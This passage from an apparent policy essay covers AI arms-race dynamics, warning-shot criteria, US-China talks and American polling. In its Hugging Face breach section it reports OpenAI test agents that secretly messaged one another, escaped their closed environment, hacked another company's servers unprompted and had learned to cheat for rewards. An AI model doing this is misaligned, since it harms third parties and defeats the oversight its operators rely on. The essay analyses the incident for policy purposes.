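Soviet records give some support to both sides of this argument. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* reports that the Soviet government ordered research on a hydrogen bomb in June 1948, after the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed it American ideas. The Joint Chiefs were therefore right that the weapon did not depend on an American decision. But Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet programme, put off new administrative decisions about it until the day Truman spoke. According to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*, Soviet officials met within four days, and on 26 February the government ordered work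 on building the bomb. American restraint might have slowed the Soviet programme but probably would not have ended it. The United States tested a large hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb of comparable design three years later.

### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, during the same scientific year that led to the Antarctic Treaty. The satellite could do little more than transmit a radio signal, but a rocket that could put it into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. An American admiral dismissed Sputnik as a piece of iron that almost anyone could launch. Even so, Americans gave it much more attention than they had given the Soviet Union's announcement that August of a successful test of a rocket that powerful.

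The United States responded to Sputnik quickly and spent heavily. The Defense Department set up a research agency, now called DARPA, in February 1958. In September, Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about a billion dollars over several years, largely for student loans and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. NASA opened in October. By 1959, the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, was roughly three times what it had been before Sputnik.

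The fear of falling behind persisted after the evidence no longer supported it. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, although the United States was ahead.

Sputnik also unintentionally helped arms control. After the launch, Eisenhower brought scientists into the White House, and they helped persuade him that a test ban was worth negotiating. The satellite had also passed over other countries without their permission, and none had seriously protested. This made it easier for the superpowers to accept the spy satellites they later used to verify compliance with SALT I.

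### DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as the best reasoning system OpenAI then sold, and let anyone download it. DeepSeek said the final training run of the underlying model cost less than $6 million, not counting earlier research. On 27 January the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, a record for one company in one day. Trump described the release as a wake-up call for American industry, and the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment.

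The comparison holds for the alarm but not for the policy, because Trump had begun changing AI policy before the market panic. He revoked Biden's main order on AI safety on 20 January. The next day he hosted the announcement of Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. On 23 January he ordered officials to write a plan for American dominance in AI. The idea of a race was older still. In 2024 a congressional commission proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches capable people at most mental tasks.

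Some policies did change after the panic. Several states and federal bodies banned DeepSeek's app from official devices. In April 2025 the federal government began to require licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to sell in China under earlier restrictions. That July the government said it would grant the licences, and in December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. DeepSeek probably had its clearest influence on the AI plan the White House published in July 2025, which encouraged American developers to release models that anyone can download.

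Congress created no new agency in 2025 in response to DeepSeek, and no spending programme on the scale of those that followed Sputnik. DeepSeek seems to have strengthened a policy the administration had already chosen.

### A model with two states

A simple model from game theory shows when a shock should lead to restraint and when it should lead to a race. Two states each choose whether to race or hold back. A state gets

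- T if it races alone;
- R if both hold back;
- P if both race;
- S if it holds back alone.

Each state most prefers to race while the other holds back (T), then joint restraint (R), then a race between both (P), and last, holding back while the other races (S). In this prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer joint restraint.

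Now add a disaster that would cost both states L, such as losing control of an AI system. It happens with probability p if one state races and with a slightly higher probability if both do. A state that races alone can expect T − pL, while joint restraint gives it R. Racing against a restrained rival therefore stops paying when

p × L > T − R.

Suppose T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and L = 20. The threshold is then (5 − 3)/20 = 0.10. The table shows what one state can expect, assuming a second racer adds 0.02 to the probability of disaster.

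| | Before the shock: p = 0.05, T = 5 | More fear: p = 0.20, T = 5 | More fear and a bigger prize: p = 0.20, T = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race while the rival holds back | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | −0.4 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Hold back while the rival races | −1 | −4 | −4 |

Before the shock, racing alone is worth 4 and joint restraint only 3. A frightening event that raises p, the probability of disaster, to 0.20 cuts the value of racing alone to 1, so neither state wants to break a joint restraint. But if the event also raises T to 9, because it shows how powerful the technology is, the threshold that p must exceed for restraint to be stable rises to (9 − 3)/20, or 0.30. Each state again does better by racing alone, even though disaster is now four times as likely. With p at 0.20, restraint is stable only if T stays below 7.

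Rendall and colleagues quote a similar warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who fear that officials in a race could accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. This would be rational in the model, where a state that believed T was 9 would accept any risk up to 30 per cent.

### Why restraint still needs assurance

Even in the middle column, a state that expects its rival to race should race too, because racing would give it −3.4 and restraint −4. Joint restraint and joint racing are then both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do.

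These payoffs determine how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back. If the rival does, the state gains 2 by holding back as well (3 rather than 1). If the rival races, the state loses 0.6 by holding back (−4 rather than −3.4). Holding back therefore has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the rival holds back is above 0.6/(2 + 0.6), or about 23 per cent. If the shock had raised p only to 0.12, the gain would be 0.4 and the required confidence 60 per cent. A more frightening danger can therefore make up for some lack of trust, as long as the prize doesn't grow with it, though verification would provide assurance more directly.

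A government can also lose this confidence by mistake. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is obviously racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), at least judging by its public words and actions. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But they add that China may feel forced to race if the story becomes widely believed.

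The hydrogen bomb debate was partly a disagreement about S, the value of holding back alone. The Joint Chiefs thought a Soviet monopoly would be a disaster. Fermi and Rabi thought the United States would remain safe, because it could detect a Soviet test and retaliate with atomic bombs. If Fermi and Rabi were right, the United States could propose a pledge with much less confidence in Stalin.

### What the model leaves out

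Private companies build most advanced AI, and their payoffs differ from those of states. A company collects much of the profit from racing but can lose no more than it owns, while the public bears the rest of the damage. If the company's own loss were 5 rather than 20, its threshold would be 0.40 instead of 0.10. Companies also lobby the governments that would have to restrain them, and Rendall and colleagues report that much of the lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry.

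Leaders have to think about their own careers as well as their country's interests. A president who holds back and turns out to be wrong may take more blame than one who joins a race everybody expected. In 1949 members of a congressional subcommittee came back from the weapons laboratories enthusiastic about the hydrogen bomb, and Truman would have had to defend to them a decision not to build it.

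The model also assumes that both states agree about p. Suppose that after a shock one government puts it at 0.20 and the other still at 0.05, with T at 5. The second will race regardless, and the first, if it knows this, will race too, despite being frightened. An event therefore has to convince both governments. This is difficult with AI because even experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is, and one country may never learn of an incident in the other's secret laboratory.

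Some people think the danger is a reason to race. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time to make superintelligence safe and let Washington negotiate from strength. In the model's terms, p would be lower if a careful state raced far ahead than if two states raced side by side. Rendall and colleagues object that the argument assumes that China would not attack first and that the United States would use its lead to work on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so. Finke estimates the lead at around seven months, which would not leave much time for that work.

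### Whether AI shocks raise the prize or the fear

Zaidi and Dafoe give two reasons to expect AI shocks to mainly raise the prize. More nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, but there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. The danger of an AI accident is also harder to picture than a ruined city. T could therefore rise with every new model while p remained theoretical.

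Some AI failures may frighten rival governments without giving them a reason to race. A government gains no advantage from an AI system that disobeys its owner, and if its own systems work in a similar way, the failure is evidence that they could disobey too. But real events often give governments reasons for both fear and competition. Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws, frightens defenders and attracts any government interested in spying. Even the 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, showed how capable the agents were.

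Castle Bravo, the American hydrogen bomb test of March 1954, contributed to both arms control and the arms race. Its fallout set off the protests that helped lead to the test ban nine years later. The test also convinced Soviet designers that an efficient design for a large hydrogen bomb existed, and they found one by the end of April, according to Goncharov.

The historical cases favour the first view, at least for the months just after a shock. A government can start a weapons programme by itself in days, but it needs its rival's consent to agree on a limit. These cases are all famous races, though, so they can't show how often a new technology starts one. All of them also began with a technology that worked as its owners intended. An AI system that badly harmed the country that built it would be a different kind of shock, and fear of the technology might then grow faster than the expected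 gain from winning the race.

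## Which AI incidents could move states

Many people who want limits on AI expect a warning shot to make those limits possible. A warning shot is an event short of global catastrophe that gives an informed person good reason to expect something worse. Governments may still ignore such an event and agree to no limits.

An ordinary accident does harm but doesn't reveal a larger danger. If a delivery robot knocks over a cyclist, people learn that delivery robots need better brakes. In a capability demonstration, the technology works as its owners intended and people find out how powerful it is, as they did with Sputnik. A catastrophe is the larger danger itself, and it may leave nobody able to respond. An event can belong to more than one of these categories. A model that finds security flaws better than any human demonstrates a capability, and it is also a warning shot for anyone who had doubted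 that criminals could soon do the same.

A warning shot also differs from Birkland's focusing event because it need not be sudden or harm anyone. If a laboratory catches its own system trying to escape, that is a warning shot, but the laboratory decides whether to tell anyone else.

### Eight criteria

In 2026 a group of AI safety researchers who favour a halt to frontier development proposed eight criteria for judging whether a possible warning shot would lead to effective action:

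1. Likely: the event could plausibly happen.
2. Timely: it happens while prevention is still possible.
3. Visceral: it makes a strong impression on people.
4. Sudden: it happens over a short enough period for people to experience it as a single moment.
5. Unexpected: it falls well outside what people thought plausible, so they can't dismiss it as bad luck.
6. Attributed: people believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did.
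7. Backlash: it makes people hostile to further AI development, rather than keen on more of it.
8. Response available: a worked-out proposal exists, with well-placed advocates.

The last criterion is close to Kingdon's policy stream. The seventh distinguishes shocks that increase fear of a technology from those that increase the benefit of mastering it.

A single event will rarely meet all eight criteria. Suppose an event happens, which is one of the criteria, and has an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting each of the other seven. It would meet them all only 21 per cent of the time (0.8⁷). That figure is too low as a forecast, because events that meet some of the criteria tend to meet others, and some criteria aren't strictly necessary. For example, governments signed the Montreal Protocol before anyone had established what caused the ozone hole.

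The criteria treat society as one audience, which is a more serious weakness for predicting treaties. An event could meet all eight in the United States and make little impression in China.

### Five kinds of incident

The table rates the prospects of five kinds of incident. Ratings in ordinary type summarise what the researchers wrote. Ratings in italics are additions, because the researchers did not analyse loss of control or job loss and left the eighth criterion out of their case studies. The military column combines several cases they discussed separately.

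| | AI-aided pandemic | Attack on infrastructure | Military use | Loss of control | Mass job loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Good | Good | Good | *Good* | *Mixed* |
| Timely | Mixed | Good | Good | *Mixed* | *Mixed* |
| Visceral | Good | Good | Mixed | *Mixed* | *Good* |
| Sudden | Good | Mixed | Poor | *Good* | *Poor* |
| Unexpected | Good | Poor | Mixed | *Mixed* | *Poor* |
| Attributed | Poor | Good | Mixed | *Good* | *Mixed* |
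| Backlash | Poor | Poor | Poor | *Good* | *Good* |
| Response available | *Mixed* | *Mixed* | *Poor* | *Mixed* | *Poor* |

A pandemic would alarm people, but they might never learn that AI had helped to start it. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a pathogen designed with AI might look natural. The company whose model gave the advice might not have kept records of it, or might choose not to search them. A careful attacker would make the evidence harder to find by spreading the work over several accounts or using a model that runs on a private computer. Governments would also want AI's help in finding a vaccine, so they could see the pandemic as a reason for more AI.

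An attack on infrastructure has to disrupt ordinary life to get noticed. In 2015 hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. In 2021 criminals locked the billing computers of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, but never touched the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline anyway, drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved. AI will probably play some part in the next big attack because attackers already use it routinely. But the obvious response is to buy AI for defence. Anthropic made that argument in November 2025, when it disclosed that hackers had used its Claude model to carry out most of a spying campaign.

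Soldiers have gradually grown used to military AI. In April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines, and newspapers treated it as defence-industry news. Ukraine presents such machines as a way to spare its soldiers' lives, and other armies will want them for the same reason. Pictures of armed robots facing a crowd in a wealthy democracy might cause more outcry, though people could well blame the police force or the robot's manufacturer.

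Job losses would make many people angry with AI, but the losses would probably build up over years and have several causes. Most remedies, such as benefits or taxes, are domestic. A government that slowed automation on its own would worry about losing business to countries that didn't. That worry gives governments some reason to want a treaty, but none has drafted one.

Loss of control has the best ratings in the table. A system that disobeys its owner should produce more fear than envy. The main weakness is timing, because a system may not frighten people enough until they can no longer stop it.

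### Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. Mythos and a rival OpenAI model had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that AI could be used to attack American banks on a large scale. Beijing wanted access to the model, but Anthropic refused, according to a New York Times report cited in Semafor's *AI tensions loom over Trump-Xi meeting*.

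This was a capability demonstration, and it looks weak on the eight criteria. It hurt nobody, and most people never saw what the model could do. Much of the reaction was a rush to find and fix flaws with AI's help. Even so, it seems to have changed official policy faster than anything else in this story. American officials told the Los Angeles Times in May that alarm over Mythos in Washington and Beijing had prompted quiet discussions about reviving talks on an emergency channel. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI dialogue he had begun, but found little interest. "That's all changed in the past few weeks," he says in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). White House officials also told the reporter Laurie Chen that systems like Mythos had made it essential to have a channel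 of communication with China.

Officials can have other reasons for saying this. Trump was about to visit Beijing, and leaders like to have something to announce. China had also suggested a formal mechanism for talks, according to Chen. The two governments had already held one official round, in Geneva in May 2024, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* They were therefore reviving an idea. But Sullivan's account of the earlier lack of interest makes it fairly likely that Mythos mattered.

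If so, the criteria may be too strict. A threat to the banking system doesn't have to be visceral for the public if it worries the treasury secretary. A dialogue needs no popular support, though a treaty that had to pass the Senate would need broader support.

### The Hugging Face breach

The clearest AI warning shot so far began in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. For the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards and put the models in a closed environment without direct internet access. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

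The agents, which were copies of the models working on the tasks, were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave one another messages. They got onto the internet and searched for the answers, which they guessed Hugging Face's site might host. From 11 July they broke into dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. No human had told them to. Most already had the answer they needed, but they misunderstood how OpenAI would mark the test and kept going for days without improving their scores. Some agents saw what the others were doing and refused to take part.

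Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack from start to finish, but it did not know whose system it was. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the leading commercial models refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Investigators instead used GLM-5.2, an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

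OpenAI's own security system raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected its tests to the breach the next day. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said publicly that its models were responsible and called the incident unprecedented. The company had missed earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July security staff dealt with an outage that the agents had caused, but the people in charge did not understand what the agents had been doing, and testing resumed. These tests also lacked the monitoring that OpenAI used on much of its other work. OpenAI believes that monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

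In August OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for itself and the world. By then it had taken the main model involved out of use and paused part of the training of its newest models. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI said the delay was costly. The breach led to some restraint, but only at one company, which could change the terms whenever it liked.

The breach does better than Mythos on the eight criteria. It came early enough for people to act on it, and OpenAI's admission made attribution unusually easy. There was also some backlash. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that the breach led to fresh calls for curbs on AI. It was less surprising than it might have been. Hugging Face said the industry had been forecasting attacks by AI agents, although few people expected the attacker to be a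 leading company's own test. The breach is weakest on viscerality, because nobody was hurt and OpenAI's customers noticed nothing.

It does worse on the five conditions Norman drew from past disasters. The cause was clear, but no international body had the authority to investigate. One American company had broken into another, so no foreign government had damage to explain at home. The US and Chinese governments shared an interest in warning each other, but in little else. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The only solution ready was for communication. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, had proposed regular meetings on a narrow agenda, modelled on the two countries' military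 talks on safety at sea.

### Whether the breach led to the incident channel

The United States and China agreed on their incident channel two months after OpenAI's disclosure. It is tempting to connect the two events, and the breach was just the sort of thing that such a channel is for. The order of events makes the connection doubtful:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic discloses Mythos |
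| Early May | Officials discuss reviving talks on an emergency channel |
| Mid-May | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to hold government talks on AI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were responsible |
| 20 September | The United States proposes an alert system for AI incidents |
| 25–26 September | Both governments announce the channel |

The breach can't explain the decision to talk, which Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported in May, or the idea of a channel, which officials were discussing before the May summit. It didn't set the date either. On the day of OpenAI's disclosure, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the September talks were already being arranged.

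The breach may still have affected what the two sides talked about. Bessent told Axios that the talks before the September summit covered uncontrolled AI agents, along with terrorists and criminals who might use AI for cyber or biological attacks. In November he said that the dialogue would deal with how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The breach happened during such an assessment. But similar subjects were under discussion before anyone knew of the breach. On 14 July, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended that the talks focus on cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable AI systems.

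Bessent named a different incident when he explained why Beijing had become more worried. He said that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and that this had helped Chinese officials realise how powerful the technology was. Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, quotes him as saying that they had underestimated their own open models. Bessent's account of Chinese thinking is second-hand, and it suits an American official to locate the danger in Chinese models. If he is right, though, Washington and Beijing were alarmed by different events. A shared shock might then be less necessary than it seems, at least for an agreement as modest as a channel.

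Some Chinese commentators did draw on the breach. A piece published by Tsinghua CISS, a research institute at Tsinghua University, cites it as a reason for sustained communication and adds that a Chinese model helped contain it. So the breach became a useful argument for people who already wanted talks.

The most likely account is that Mythos helped start the process, a planned summit gave it a deadline, and the breach made the channel easier to justify. There would probably have been a channel even without the breach. The evidence could change if officials publish their records, as it did for the test ban.

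### When AI is only loosely involved

The sixth criterion is about what people believe, so an event could succeed as a warning shot even if AI had little to do with it. Two invented examples illustrate this.

Suppose researchers use an AI model to find a serious flaw in the software that most of a country's banks run on. Word leaks before the banks have installed the fix, and customers hurry to withdraw their money, though no attack follows.

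Human programmers, not AI, created this flaw, and AI helped other people find it. Someone who fears AI could call this a narrow escape, while someone who sells it could claim a success for AI-assisted defence. Both would be partly right, so such a scare is a poor basis for demanding limits on AI.

The connection could be even weaker. Suppose that card payments and railway signals fail across a country on the same morning, in a month when newspapers are full of stories about AI hackers. Many people blame AI. Engineers later trace the payment failure to a worn-out part, and the signal failure to the railway's own hasty repair of a flaw that AI had found.

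These failures would meet most of the criteria far better than the Hugging Face breach. They would be sudden, and anyone stuck on a platform would remember them. It would be dishonest for advocates of limits to let the public go on believing that AI was to blame, and it probably would not work for long. The companies would have every reason to publish the real causes, and the public would then be more sceptical of the next warning.

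Negotiators also need to be more exact about cause than voters do, because they have to write down what an agreement covers. It is unclear whether the signal failure would count as an AI incident that one government should report to another. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel.

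### Habituation

People may also get used to AI incidents before one is bad enough to make governments act. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, it said it expected attacks by AI agents to become more common. If it is right, the tenth such attack will get much less attention than the first, even if it does more damage. Each incident that draws little reaction makes it harder for later ones to meet the criteria of suddenness and surprise.

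Research on climate change suggests that this effect is real and depends partly on how the evidence is presented. In experiments by Rachit Dubey and colleagues, some people saw a chart of gradually rising winter temperatures, and others saw a yes-or-no record of whether a lake had frozen each year. Those who saw the lake record thought the climate had changed more than those who saw the temperatures did.

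A few facts about AI are of this second kind. In July 2026, for the first time, a leading AI company said that its models had broken into another company's systems without being told to. Some AI safety advocates therefore want government testing institutes to publish a prominent joint report every six months instead of releasing test results a few at a time. This seems sensible, though nobody has shown that a report about AI would affect ministers the way a chart about a lake affected volunteers.

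People don't always get used to repeated incidents. Public anger over nuclear fallout grew over years as the fallout accumulated, and Baumgartner and colleagues' sandpile model allows for the same kind of buildup. But fallout landed on people who got nothing in return, whereas most people who read about AI incidents use AI and like what it does for them. The more a country depends on a system, the more its government will prefer a quick repair to a ban.

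### One company's fault

After an incident, people can blame the technology or the company. In experiments in the 1980s, the political scientist Shanto Iyengar found that how television covered a problem affected whom viewers held responsible. Stories about a particular poor person led viewers to blame the poor, while stories about poverty in general led them to blame society and government. An AI incident usually reaches the public as a story about a particular company, so people may blame the company rather than the technology.

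OpenAI's account of the breach supports both readings. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, left its monitoring off and missed the signs in May, so a reader could conclude that more careful companies need not worry. But OpenAI also traced the behaviour to ordinary features of training. Its models had learned to cheat on tasks because cheating earned rewards, and they rarely gave up on tasks they could not solve. OpenAI warned that other companies' models, including openly available ones, would soon be as capable. If the second reading is correct, Chinese developers that train their models in similar ways should worry too.

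Blaming the company is politically convenient. Bessent said in October that the people at the laboratories have to accept responsibility, and that executives who fear losing control of their models should slow down. A government that takes this view needs at most to regulate its own companies and has little to ask of a foreign government. Beijing could just as easily treat the breach as American carelessness.

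The Hugging Face case suggests that advocates have more time to explain an AI incident than some of them think. Some believe that the first interpretation sticks within two or three days, so they need an explanation ready in advance. In this case, the public story for five days was about an unknown attacker and a company that had fought back with its own AI. The story changed completely when OpenAI said that its model was responsible, and *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) is typical of the coverage that followed. A striking new fact can apparently displace an interpretation even after most of a week.

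AI companies usually have the best evidence of a warning shot and the most to lose by sharing it. In this case, OpenAI disclosed its part quickly, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to the police. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, the public might have learned much less.

### The case against hoping for one

The researchers who drew up the eight criteria wanted largely to discourage people from waiting for a warning shot. They think it quite plausible that no warning shot will produce an adequate response, and conclude that governments should act on the existing arguments. They have a good case, because a strategy that depends on a warning shot fails if none comes, if it comes too late, or if governments respond by racing. The warning shot may also be a tragedy itself, and anyone counting on one has a motive to exaggerate small incidents or,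 at worst, to cause a larger one.

The usual reply is that preparing for a warning shot is different from hoping for one, just as doctors who plan for an epidemic don't want one. Advocates who write about such preparations say that nobody should try to cause a warning shot, and that a good strategy should work without one.

This answers the charge of recklessness, but not the practical question of where to put effort. People who believe governments will move only after a shock may neglect the slower work of persuading officials now, while those who expect no useful shock may have nothing ready when one arrives. The history of treaties gives some support to both views, since the Chernobyl conventions followed a disaster and the Antarctic Treaty did not.

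Clear rules about who must report a worrying test result, and to whom, would help outsiders recognise a warning shot and help a company prevent one. At OpenAI, the first signs appeared more than six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but the staff who saw them had no clear rule for reporting them.

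## What shifts in elite and public opinion can change

An AI incident can help bring about an agreement only if it changes what people want from their governments. Opinion can also shift without an incident, and most Americans already want AI to develop more slowly. But that preference puts little pressure on a president unless voters care enough about AI for it to affect their votes, and leaders expect to lose something by ignoring them.

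### What Americans prefer

From 24 to 28 September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. Sixty-four per cent thought it was too fast, 8 per cent too slow and about a quarter about right. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

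The figure was almost the same in February, at 63 per cent, in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. Between the two polls, Anthropic disclosed Mythos and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The comparison is rough because the pollsters offered slightly different answer choices, but Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also shows little change. In September, 53 per cent of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The year's best-known incidents seem to have influenced officials more than the public.

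Quinnipiac also gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent chose to slow down. Campaigners often report more support for stopping. In October 2025, 64 per cent of adults wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe, according to Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports similar support for a bill that would also ban superintelligence. The most likely reason for the gap is that many people who would accept a pause would prefer a slowdown, which Quinnipiac offered as an option.

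Wording matters in other ways too. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent (*The AI Safety Majority*). Roser (2026) compares five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and finds more negative than positive views in all of them, although the shares vary. Polls are therefore a better guide to which side has the majority than to how large it is.

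Quinnipiac found that 73 per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Someone who worries more about people misusing AI might be satisfied by an agreement to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists, even if it did not limit what the United States and China build.

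### China and treaties in the polls

Americans give less consistent answers when pollsters mention China. A September 2026 Politico poll found that 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same people were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind, according to Goddard (2026) in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*. Yet Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that in April a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead.

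Pollsters rarely ask about international AI agreements, even though an agreement is supposed to spare a country the choice between safety and keeping up with other countries. The closest question is in a July 2025 University of Maryland survey, described in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. After reading arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which would fire without a human decision, 74 per cent of respondents favoured working for such a treaty and an international agency to enforce it, including 75 per cent of Republicans and 77 per cent of Democrats. The university put support at 81 per cent in 2024.

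This is encouraging for a treaty on weapons but weak evidence of support for limits on training commercial systems. Support might also fall if people considered that China could cheat. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, 74 per cent of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI. A pollster could learn more by describing a specific treaty, under which China and the United States would send inspectors into each other's data centres.

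### How much people care

Jain, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction likely but did not name AI, so only about 2 per cent thought extinction likely and also named AI as a top issue.

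These people may be acting rationally. They may doubt that any candidate can do much about extinction, while their rent and medical bills are due this month. Or they may be giving a pollster an answer they have hardly thought about. In either case, a senator is unlikely to lose their votes over the issue.

Suppose, for illustration, that a third of the 6 per cent would change their vote over AI, and that two-thirds of those want limits while the rest oppose them. A candidate who backed limits would gain 1.3 per cent of the electorate and lose 0.7 per cent. The net gain of about 0.7 points could decide a very close race, but few others.

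Voters seem to care more about data centres. Sixty-five per cent opposed building one in their community, mostly because of electricity costs, water use and noise, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). Data centres became an issue in several major races in the November midterm elections. But a voter who objects to the noise can be satisfied if the company builds elsewhere, which does nothing to limit AI. Campaigners for a treaty may find allies among these voters, but they shouldn't assume that these voters support a treaty.

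### Whether leaders pay

Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67 per cent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI in the September AP-NORC poll. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control was highly important, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China, which suggests that the public's priorities differ from Trump's.

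The political damage to him is harder to see. In the same poll, 23 per cent trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither. Voters who want a slowdown can't easily punish one party if they expect no better from the other.

Supporting limits could also hurt leaders politically. The Star reports that AI investors and executives have put tens of millions of dollars into the midterms to elect friendly candidates and lobby for light regulation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* adds that about 40 per cent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI. A president who agreed to a limit could be blamed within days for a fall in people's savings, and nobody would notice if the limit had prevented a disaster.

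This could change if one party took up the issue, and there are signs of a partisan divide. Since 2023, the share of liberals who worry that AI could end humanity has risen from 42 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives has stayed at about 45 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. A divide would give Democratic politicians a reason to campaign on AI, but it would also make a treaty harder to ratify, since ratification requires two-thirds of the Senate, which nearly always takes votes from both parties.

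### Chinese opinion

People outside the West tend to view AI more favourably. Gallup found that feelings about AI were more positive than negative in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, 2026). In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans.

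The Chinese figure is probably too high for the country as a whole. Ipsos surveys people online, and it warns that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. Foreign pollsters in China must also work through licensed local firms, and the authorities must approve their questions.

People may also hide their views. The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found in 2024 that over 90 per cent of Chinese respondents expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 per cent did when the survey method concealed each person's answer. AI is a less dangerous subject than the Party, so the distortion is probably smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

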